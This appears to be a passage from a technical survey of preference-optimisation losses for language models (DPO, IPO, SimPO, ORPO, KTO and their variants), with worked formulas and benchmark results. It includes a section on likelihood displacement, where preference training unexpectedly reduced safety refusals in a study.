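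The two responses can also become too similar. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with self-rewarding and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs from each round. The score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its original size, as the worst samples improved along with the best. They argue that the training signal then disappears. They show that the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities is at most a constant times the distance between the responses' internal representations, so similar responses produce updates that nearly cancel. The constant can differ between pairs, which weakens the conclusion. Noisy labels may matter as much, because the judge's errors decide which response it prefers when the two are almost equally good.

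To maintain a quality gap between the preferred and rejected responses, they can take the rejected one from the original SFT model, whose worst samples remain poor. For the preferred response, they first train a temporary model on such pairs and use it to generate new candidates. If its best candidate scores higher than the current model's best, it becomes the preferred response. The current model then trains on the improved pairs. Two rounds of this gave Llama-3.1-8B a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% for four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding with a similar amount of computation. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.4, compared with 21.5 for ordinary self-rewarding. Older rejected responses helped here too, this time with a judge choosing among them.

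More rounds can also make a model worse than it was at the start. In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, the model started with a length-controlled win rate of 8.7%. Repeated SFT on its own highest-rated responses gave 9.0%, 9.6%, 8.8% and 6.6% over four rounds, while SPIN gave 5.6% and 7.1% in its first two. When Tang and colleagues extended SPPO to nine rounds, the third was the best.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes the early plateau in self-rewarding training to the judge, which earlier methods did little to improve. It adds a step in which the model evaluates its own judgements and trains on the results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, and its Arena-Hard score from 20.6% to 29.1%. Training the judge can therefore postpone the plateau, but a model that evaluates its own judgements may still favour those that share its biases.

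When training runs for several rounds, keeping the checkpoint from each is useful because the last is often not the best. A judge not used in training can compare the checkpoints on a fixed set of prompts. The same judge can score a few hundred of the new pairs before each round. If the score gap between preferred and rejected responses has fallen sharply, or the preferred responses win mainly by being longer, changing how the pairs are built makes more sense than training on them.

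## Choosing the margin, the reference model and the length normalisation

After choosing a set of pairs, a developer still has to choose a loss. Plain DPO sets no limit on how far apart the two responses' scores should move. It scores each response relative to a reference model and sums log-probabilities over tokens without normalising for length. Each of these choices can cause problems, and each has at least one alternative.

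$\Delta$ denotes the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, so DPO's margin is $\beta\Delta$. In the earlier worked pair, where the preferred response had become five times as likely as the rejected one, $\Delta$ is log 5, or 1.609.

### IPO: a target for the gap

The DPO loss for a single label, $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows. Disagreement between annotators can limit how large $\Delta$ becomes. If 80% of annotators prefer one response and the data include every vote, the average loss is lowest at $\beta\Delta = \log 4$, or about 1.39. But most data sets have one label per pair, so the observed agreement is 100% and no finite $\Delta$ minimises the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that the optimal policy then gives the rejected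 response a probability of zero, however large $\beta$ is. They suggest that RLHF is less prone to this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the reward with $p(y)$, the probability that $y$ beats a random response from the data. Since $p(y)$ can't exceed 1, the KL penalty always keeps some force. The formula for the best policy now gives $\Delta = (p(y_w)-p(y_l))/\beta$. Nobody knows $p(y)$, but a squared error on the individual labels has the same minimum. Each pair enters twice, once in its labelled order with a target of $1/\beta$ and once in reverse with a target of 0:

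$$\frac12\left[\left(\Delta-\frac1\beta\right)^2+(-\Delta)^2\right]=\left(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2+\frac{1}{4\beta^2}$$

The constant does not affect training, so the IPO loss is the squared term on the right. This step assumes that both responses come from the same distribution, which is false when every pair consists of one response from a strong model and one from a weak model.

With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target gap is 5. The worked pair has a gap of 1.609, so its loss is (1.609 − 5)², or about 11.5. At a gap of 5, the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of 148 and IPO's gradient is zero, whereas DPO still gives the pair a weight of 0.38. If the gap exceeds 5, IPO reduces it.

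Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this only on toy problems. One had three possible responses, which the data ranked consistently. DPO converged to always giving the top response, whatever the value of $\beta$, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when $\beta$ was large.

Using one target for every pair ignores the length of the responses and the strength of the preference. Two 20-token answers and two 2,000-token essays both get a target of 5, and so do a slight preference and a glaring error. The target is also relative to the reference model, so a policy can meet it and still make the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. If the reference makes the rejected response $e^8$ times as likely, a policy that exactly meets the target of 5 still makes it $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves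 that this happens whenever the reference favours the rejected response by more than the target. IPO also limits only the ratio between the two probabilities, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, so both can still move away from the reference together.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Assuming that some labels are wrong also leads to a finite margin. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, supposes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels point the wrong way. Its loss, as Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes it, is

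$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The gradient reaches zero at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 10%, that margin is 2.2, or a gap of 22 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

Robust DPO, from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues in 2024, starts from the same assumption but uses a loss whose average over the random flips equals the DPO loss on correct labels. With $L(\Delta)$ for the DPO loss, the condition is $(1-\varepsilon)\tilde L(\Delta)+\varepsilon\tilde L(-\Delta)=L(\Delta)$, and the solution is

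$$\tilde L(\Delta)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\Delta)-\varepsilon\,L(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This corrects the bias when averaged over many labels. For a single pair with one label, however, $\tilde L$ has no minimum. It keeps falling linearly as $\Delta$ grows, so the gradient never reaches zero. Conservative DPO is biased but safer in this respect.

Both methods need an estimate of $\varepsilon$ and apply it equally to every pair. Such a loss barely helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so removing or relabelling doubtful pairs may be a better use of effort.

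### The two effects of beta

The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The $\beta$ inside $\sigma$ sets how quickly a pair's weight shrinks as $\Delta$ grows, and the $\beta$ in front scales the whole gradient. With plain gradient descent, halving $\beta$ at the start of training therefore has the same effect as halving the learning rate.

Kruzhilov shows that, as a result, lowering $\beta$ doesn't always let the policy move further. Suppose that training on a pair effectively stops when the size of this derivative falls to a small threshold $\tau$. It then stops at the gap

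$$\Delta^*=\frac1\beta\log\left(\frac\beta\tau-1\right)$$

If $\beta$ is below $2\tau$, the gradient starts below the threshold and the policy hardly moves. The gap is largest when $\beta$ is about $4.6\tau$ and shrinks above that. When Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with plain gradient descent, the KL divergence per token reached 0.83 with $\beta = 0.002$ but only 0.54 with $\beta = 0.01$, and it barely changed at the smallest values of $\beta$. The divergence peaked near $\beta = 0.003$, far below the usual 0.1, so in the normal range a larger $\beta$ still keeps the policy closer to the reference. AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales gradients, also hides much of the effect.

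The consequence for monitoring matters more in practice. Because the DPO loss depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$, equal losses can conceal very different policies. Two of Kruzhilov's runs on UltraFeedback had nearly identical validation losses, one with $\beta = 0.01$ and the other with $\beta = 0.02$ and half the learning rate. Their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and their length-controlled win rates by about 14 percentage points. Kruzhilov therefore rescales the loss to

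$$\frac1\beta\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}$$

The rescaled loss has the same optimum as DPO. For the worked pair, it turns the ordinary losses of 0.616 ($\beta = 0.1$) and 0.182 ($\beta = 1$) into −0.77 and −0.51. To keep the same updates under plain gradient descent, a developer must multiply the learning rate by $\beta$. Rescaling makes runs easier to compare but isn't guaranteed to produce a better model, and benchmark scores showed no significant difference in eight paired runs.

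Some variants adjust these quantities during training. β-DPO (Wu and colleagues, 2024) computes a new $\beta$ for each batch from the apparent quality and difficulty of its pairs. According to Kruzhilov's analysis, a batch with a lower $\beta$ also gets a smaller update, and AdamW can't fully remove a factor that varies between batches. A gain from β-DPO could therefore come from reweighting the batches. AlphaDPO (2025) keeps $\beta$ fixed and uses the loss $-\log\sigma(u-c)$, where $u$ is the scaled difference between the two responses' scores and $c$ varies from pair to pair. A pair with a larger $c$ keeps a high weight for longer.

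### How length enters the loss

A response's log-probability is a sum of negative numbers, one per token, so long responses tend to have low totals. Suppose the preferred response is four times as long as the rejected one:

| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 50 |
| Average log-probability per token, reference | −0.52 | −0.78 |
| Average log-probability per token, policy | −0.50 | −0.80 |
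| Total log-probability, policy | −100 | −40 |
| Log-ratio | 4 | −1 |

The rejected response as a whole is $e^{60}$ times as likely as the preferred one, although the preferred one's tokens are more probable on average. A loss that compared total log-probabilities would push up the probability of the longer, preferred response until the order reversed. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that training on such a loss produced long, repetitive answers.

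DPO avoids the problem at the start of training, because subtracting the reference model's totals leaves both log-ratios at zero. But the log-ratios are also sums over tokens, so although training in the example changed the average by 0.02 per token on each side, the longer response accounts for 4 of the 5 points in $\Delta$. If judges tend to prefer long answers, small changes spread over many tokens can easily enlarge the margin, and the policy can learn to write longer responses.

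R-DPO, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a length penalty:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

The penalty has a plus sign because the extra term stands for the part of the preference that length could explain, which the policy then need not learn. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the value inside $\sigma$ rises from 0.5 to 2.0 for the pair in the table, and the pair's weight falls from 0.38 to 0.12. A pair whose preferred response is shorter gains weight. In Meng and colleagues' tests, R-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from DPO's 15.1% to 17.4% on Mistral-7B, but lowered it from 18.2% to 17.6% on Llama-3-8B.

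### SimPO: averages without a reference model

Meng and colleagues propose a more thorough change. A model generates text from its own probabilities, without consulting a reference model, so they argue that the training score should depend on those probabilities alone. After DPO, they looked at the training pairs whose preferred response had the higher implicit reward. In almost half of them, the preferred response still had the lower average log-probability. SimPO uses the average itself as the score and requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed amount $\gamma$:

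$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

With $\beta = 2$, the pair in the table has scores of −1.0 and −1.6, a lead of 0.6. If $\gamma$ is 1, the lead is 0.4 less than $\gamma$ and the pair has a weight of 0.60. Without $\gamma$, the weight would be 0.35.

Dividing by length also changes each token's weight in the gradient. A token in the rejected 50-token response has four times the weight of one in the preferred 200-token response, so training pushes the probabilities of the rejected tokens down harder than it pushes those of the preferred tokens up.

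Length-controlled win rates show how much each part contributes:

| Loss | Mistral-7B after SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |

Without length normalisation, SimPO does worse than DPO. The margin $\gamma$ matters much less for the Instruct model, where the best value was 0.3, compared with 1.6 for the other model. As $\gamma$ increased, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell, and the preferred responses became less probable.

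SimPO weakens the correlation between length and average log-probability, which was 0.34 on held-out responses, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation. But DPO's generated answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, so a stronger correlation doesn't necessarily mean longer output.

SimPO leaves out the reference model, which cut running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%. DPO saves as much memory when the reference log-probabilities are stored. Without a reference model, SimPO has no explicit anchor to the original model. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with well-tuned settings, which they attribute to low learning rates, varied data and the robustness of the models, but they warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. On GSM8K, the Mistral-7B SFT model fell from 28.1% to 22.2% with SimPO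 and to 21.8% with DPO, so DPO's anchor did not prevent the drop there.

### ORPO: preference training during SFT

SFT on good responses can also make bad ones more likely. When Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on only the preferred responses of the Anthropic HH data, the log-probabilities of the rejected ones rose alongside them. ORPO therefore adds a comparison to the SFT loss and does all the training in one stage. Let $p(y)$ be the exponential of the average log-probability per token, which is a typical token probability. The loss is

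$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

In the example with 200 and 50 tokens, $p$ is 0.61 for the preferred response and 0.45 for the rejected one. The SFT term is 0.50 and the comparison term adds $0.425\lambda$. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so the SFT term makes up most of the loss.

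ORPO has no reference model and needs half as many forward passes per batch as DPO. It also had the best GSM8K score, 42.2%, of the methods Meng and colleagues applied to the Mistral-7B SFT model. They attribute this to ORPO's SFT term, but ORPO lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's score from 40.5% to 36.9%.

Merging SFT and preference training into one stage appears to reduce quality. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with ORPO in one stage and got a length-controlled win rate of 14.8%. Running SFT first and then training on the comparison term alone gave 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. In another setup, multiplying the log-odds by a tuned $\beta$ added about 3.5 points to this two-stage version.

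ORPO may also reduce variety among answers to the same prompt. When Hong and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from Phi-2, the average cosine similarity was 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after DPO. However, ORPO's answers to different prompts were less alike than DPO's. Their Llama-2 results show the same pattern but are less reliable, because the DPO model produced outputs that the AlpacaEval judge could not evaluate.

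### KTO: single responses marked good or bad

Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer and never show a second. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such data. They took the idea from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome relative to a reference point and may weigh losses more heavily than gains. With $r$ for a response's log-ratio and $z$ for the reference point, the loss is

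$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z))\big] & \text{for a good response}\\[4pt]\lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z-r))\big] & \text{for a bad one}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z$ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. If the policy raises the log-ratios of good responses by moving away from the reference model indiscriminately, $z$ rises too and the loss hardly improves. Sampling from the policy to measure $z$ would be slow, so KTO pairs each prompt with a response to a different prompt in the batch, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative average with zero. This takes an extra forward pass.

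KTO also differs from DPO in how it weights examples whose labels disagree with the model's scores. Its gradient is largest when $r$ equals $z$ and shrinks as they move apart. A response marked good whose scaled score is 4 below the reference point gets 7% of the maximum weight, whereas a DPO pair with a margin of −4 gets 98%. KTO therefore gives little weight to many mislabelled examples, but also to correctly labelled ones that are hard for the model. Replacing $\sigma$ with $\log\sigma$, which restores DPO's behaviour, lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 53.5% to 42.5%.

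The coefficients $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight on good examples be 1 to 1.5 times that on bad ones. With 1,000 good examples and 10,000 bad ones, setting $\lambda_U$ to 1 puts $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. After they discarded 90% of the good examples for Llama-7B and adjusted the weights, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs.

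KTO can also use ordinary pairs by splitting each into a good answer and a bad one. On UltraFeedback, the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% on GSM8K after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. The gap was smaller on OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations, where Mistral-7B's answers beat the data set's own responses 65.2% of the time after KTO and 60.0% after DPO. KTO with only one response per prompt gave 63.1%, which is within the margin of error of DPO's result. However, splitting pairs loses information, because a good answer that narrowly lost to a better one counts as bad.

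### Pairwise and pointwise losses

DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO's comparison term are pairwise, because they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. KTO is pointwise, because it scores each response separately. Several pointwise losses use paired data but still give each response its own direction or target. These are three of them, in the notation of Gorbatovski and colleagues, with $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the log-ratios:

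| Loss | Formula | Effect when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| APO-zero | $-\sigma(\beta r_w)+\sigma(\beta r_l)$ | Pushes $r_w$ up and $r_l$ down, with no fixed target |
| NCA | $-\log\sigma(\beta r_w)-\frac12\log\sigma(-\beta r_w)-\frac12\log\sigma(-\beta r_l)$ | Moves $r_w$ towards 6.9 and pushes $r_l$ down |
| Cal-DPO | $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+\big(r_w-\frac1{2\beta}\big)^2+\big(r_l+\frac1{2\beta}\big)^2$ | Moves $r_w$ towards 5 and $r_l$ towards −5 |

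Cal-DPO's loss contains a pairwise term, but the two squared terms dominate it. In the worked pair, lowering the probabilities from 0.10 and 0.02 to 0.01 and 0.002 leaves the DPO loss unchanged but raises the Cal-DPO loss from 35.4 to 47.0.

This control seems to reduce performance. Llama 3.1 8B scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard when Gorbatovski and colleagues trained it with each of four pairwise losses, and between 13.5% and 17.3% with each of four pointwise ones. They suggest that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to move the scores of all responses to a prompt up or down together. Such a shift doesn't change which response ranks higher, and a pairwise loss doesn't reward it. The theory predicts little difference between the two kinds of loss when a task is very easy or very hard for the model, and the methods did perform similarly on a simple summarisation task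 and with a 3-billion-parameter model. These findings concern fixed data sets, so they may not hold when the policy generates new pairs during training.

### Settings and recent recipes

The symbol $\beta$ appears in most of these losses, but a good value for one can be useless for another. The ranges below come from Meng and colleagues for DPO and SimPO, and from Ethayarajh and colleagues for KTO. For ORPO, $\lambda$ comes from Hong and colleagues, and the learning rates come from a search by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

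| Loss | Main settings | Learning rate | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β from 0.01 to 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| SimPO | β from 2 to 2.5, γ from 0.3 to 1.6 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | No |
| ORPO, one stage | λ from 0.1 to 0.25 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | No |
| KTO | β from 0.05 to 0.5 | about 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |

SimPO's $\beta$ is larger than DPO's because it multiplies an average over tokens instead of a sum. KTO usually needs 2 to 10 times DPO's learning rate, so running it with DPO's settings would put it at a disadvantage.

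Recent open recipes, including those for Olmo 3 and Thomson, have mostly stayed close to DPO. Tülu 3 divided the log-ratios by response length. Hugging Face chose a pointwise loss, APO, for SmolLM3, its 3-billion-parameter model from July 2025.

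## When the preferred response also loses probability

In the earlier worked pair, both responses started at a probability of 0.05, and DPO raised the preferred one to 0.10 and lowered the rejected one to 0.02. Suppose further training lowers them to 0.01 and 0.001. The preferred response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one instead of five, so the margin grows from 0.161 to 0.230 and the loss falls from 0.616 to 0.585. Yet the preferred response has a fifth of the probability it had before training.

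This is likelihood displacement, and it is common in practice. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the average log-probabilities from a run with GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from the Anthropic HH data:

| Epoch | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Most DPO runs last only a few epochs, so changes this large are unusual, though changes in this direction are typical. A developer who tracked only the gap between the preferred and rejected responses would see steady progress.

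### When a training step lowers the preferred response

A margin can grow because both responses gain probability and the preferred one gains more, because both lose and the rejected one loses more, or because only the rejected one loses. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out which of these a small training step produces. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A DPO step on the pair moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so it changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to

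$$\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$$

The first term is the effect of raising the preferred response's probability, and the second is a side effect of lowering the rejected response's probability. The two gradients usually point in similar directions, so this side effect usually lowers the preferred response's probability too.

For example, if the gradients for the preferred and rejected responses have lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, the preferred response's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one's by 1.2 − 4 = −2.8. The margin grows by 2.6 even though the preferred response becomes less likely. If the gradients had equal lengths, the first term in the preferred response's change would be at least as large as the second. A small step on the pair then could not make its own preferred response less likely, though steps on other pairs still could.

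### Where the lost probability goes

Because probabilities sum to 1, other responses must gain the probability that the pair loses. In the worked example, their total probability rises from 0.88 to 0.989. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement". It calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

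A fall in the probability of the preferred response may do no harm when the prompt has many other good answers, as a request to explain photosynthesis does. A mathematics problem has few correct answers, so almost any shift away from a correct solution makes wrong ones more likely. Razin and colleagues suggest that this is why DPO often lowers scores on mathematics benchmarks.

In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about models that describe images. Good and bad descriptions of the same picture share many correct words, so making the bad description less likely can also make those words less likely in the good one. They argue that the model then relies on what usually appears in text instead of what is in the picture. Their remedy kept the preferred response's implicit reward from falling and generally improved hallucination scores, but it also changed how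 length enters the loss, so the result doesn't isolate displacement as the cause of the hallucinations.

Another account predicts that the lost probability goes to whatever is already most likely. Lowering the score of one token raises the others' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the score of a token with a probability of 0.9 rises 900 times as much as that of one with 0.001. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, and attributes the fall in most responses' probabilities during DPO to large downward pushes on rejected responses that are already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) treats squeezing as separate from a general downward drift in the probabilities of both responses. Squeezing can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues prove that in the linear model originally used to derive the effect, the upward push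 on the preferred response always outweighs it.

Razin and colleagues examined directly where the lost probability goes. They used a prompt that asks whether the model would make a certain statement, with a single-token answer, and ran DPO on that one prompt for 100 steps. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to "yes" and to versions with a leading space. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained.

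The appendix makes this second result less alarming. "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 nearly all of the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a leading space. The reversal of meaning was temporary, though it would still matter in a real run that stopped while it lasted.

### Why similar responses are risky

The model scores each possible next token by the inner product of that token's vector and the hidden embedding, which the network computes from the text so far. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the two token vectors. Whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out, and what remains may favour a third word.

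In an invented two-dimensional example, the first number measures how strongly a word denies something and the second measures how casual it is. "No" scores 0.5 lower than "Never" on the first and 0.5 higher on the second, so "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, 0.5).

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0.2) | −0.4 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
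| Never | (1.5, −0.3) | −0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Yes | (−1, 0.2) | +0.6 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

"Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so training the model to avoid "Never" moves it away from denial, and "Yes" gains the most probability. The example treats the token vectors as fixed, although training also updates them. In all six combinations of model and word pair that Razin and colleagues measured, the larger part of the difference between the two tokens' vectors was perpendicular to the preferred token's vector.

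For longer responses, they propose the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

This score is the gradient condition with the sign reversed and the gradients replaced by the embedding sums, so a high score predicts that the preferred response will lose probability. Computing it takes one forward pass over the data.

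To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. For all three models, the probability of preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. Edit distance did not predict displacement, although earlier work in controlled settings had suggested that pairs with few edits cause it. DCRM's bias towards such pairs may therefore matter less on ordinary data than it first appears.

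CHES has a length bias. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B, so longer responses add more positive terms. If every embedding were the same vector of length 1, a 100-token preferred response and a 200-token rejected one would score 100 × 200 − 100² = 10,000. With the lengths swapped, the score would be −20,000. A filter on the raw score would therefore keep pairs whose preferred response is the longer one. Razin and colleagues filter with a version that divides the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second by the square of the preferred response's length, which gives zero in both cases.

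### Training on refusals that lowered the refusal rate

The clearest evidence of harm comes from an attempt to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct safer. Both models already refused most unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from each model to about 370 unsafe training prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. They always ranked a refusal above a response that complied, and used a small reward model to rank responses of the same type. Both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts.

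One epoch of DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. In one case, both sampled responses had declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, and after training the model wrote it. With batches of 32, the epoch took only about a dozen updates. The learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ was the largest tried that kept training stable and five times the default in the original DPO paper, so a lower rate might have caused a smaller drop in refusals.

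They then tried three changes. The table gives the change in the preferred responses' average log-probability over the training set:

| Training | Gemma | Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO plus an SFT loss on the preferred response | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on other models' responses, always a refusal over a non-refusal | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
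| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT loss |

After filtering, the preferred refusals still lost a lot of probability, yet the model refused more often. Filtering removed high-scoring pairs, which tended to contain two responses of the same type, so most of the remaining pairs contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal. Probability lost by one refusal could then move to other refusals. We therefore can't tell from the preferred response's log-probability alone whether displacement is harmful.

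The evidence that the filter works is weaker than the evidence for the problem it was meant to fix. The filter kept 5% of the data, which is fewer than 20 pairs, and the problem returned when it kept more than 15%. The filtered data was not compared with a random subset of the same size, so some of the protection may have come from training less. Where responses are already labelled by type, as they were here, dropping pairs whose responses are the same type is simpler than computing CHES. Training only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with two non-refusals, lowered the refusal rate as much as training on all the data.

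### Two early repairs

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty when the preferred response falls below its reference probability. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the log-ratios, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[r_w-r_l-\lambda\max(0,-r_w)\big]\Big)$$

When the probabilities in the worked pair are 0.01 and 0.001, $r_w$ is −1.609 and $r_w - r_l$ is 2.303. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty shrinks the bracket to 0.693 and raises the loss from 0.585 to 0.659. At probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, the penalty is zero and the loss is 0.616, so the displaced policy no longer has the lower loss. When the preferred response's probability is below its reference value, the penalty multiplies the upward push on that response by $1+\lambda$. In the example with gradients of lengths 1 and 2, any $\lambda$ above 0.2 would have stopped that probability from falling.

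The other repair adds an imitation loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

Several groups proposed methods in 2024 that add the preferred response's log-probability to the DPO objective, weighted by $\alpha$. Some divide this term by the response's length. The term's weight doesn't shrink as the margin grows, and even a small $\alpha$ can have a large effect. At the start of training with $\beta = 0.1$, DPO multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by 0.05, so without length normalisation an $\alpha$ of 0.1 triples the weight on the preferred response. Other methods instead change the relative weights of the two responses.

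### Keeping the pair's total probability steady

Both repairs can keep the probability of poor responses high. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, instead propose holding the pair's total probability steady. They trace displacement to the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels out of the loss and leaves that total undetermined.

In one example, a model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the training data contain only a preference for B over A. DPO can fit this preference while lowering the probabilities of both A and B, which raises the probability of C even though C isn't in the data. If the probabilities of A and B must still add up to 0.7, the model can learn the preference by changing them to 0.2 and 0.5, for instance, and C stays at 0.3.

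The simplest form of their penalty is

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty in the worked pair rises from 0.03 at probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02 to 4.87 at 0.01 and 0.001. Real responses have such small probabilities that this version would be unstable. The tested method, N-DPO, therefore replaces each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, both in the penalty and in the DPO loss. These means aren't shares of the policy's probability, and two of them can sum to more than 1, so N-DPO doesn't literally preserve the pair's total probability. The missing constraint also explains only why the total can change, not why it tends to fall. The gradient condition is more informative about the fall.

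Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average change from the starting model on seven tests of knowledge and common sense:

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 / −2.80 | 21.7 / −3.25 | 9.0 / −1.58 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 / −0.98 | 25.0 / +3.04 | 9.9 / +0.72 |
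| DPO plus SFT loss | 20.1 / +3.88 | 4.1 / +0.53 | 2.7 / −4.89 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 / +0.81 | 15.9 / +1.38 | 4.4 / +1.28 |

N-DPO improved on DPO on every reported measure. Length normalisation may account for part of the gain, although removing the penalty lowered the AlpacaEval score. The penalty was less reliable with SimPO, where it improved Llama's benchmark average but lowered its win rate from 26.7% to 25.5%.

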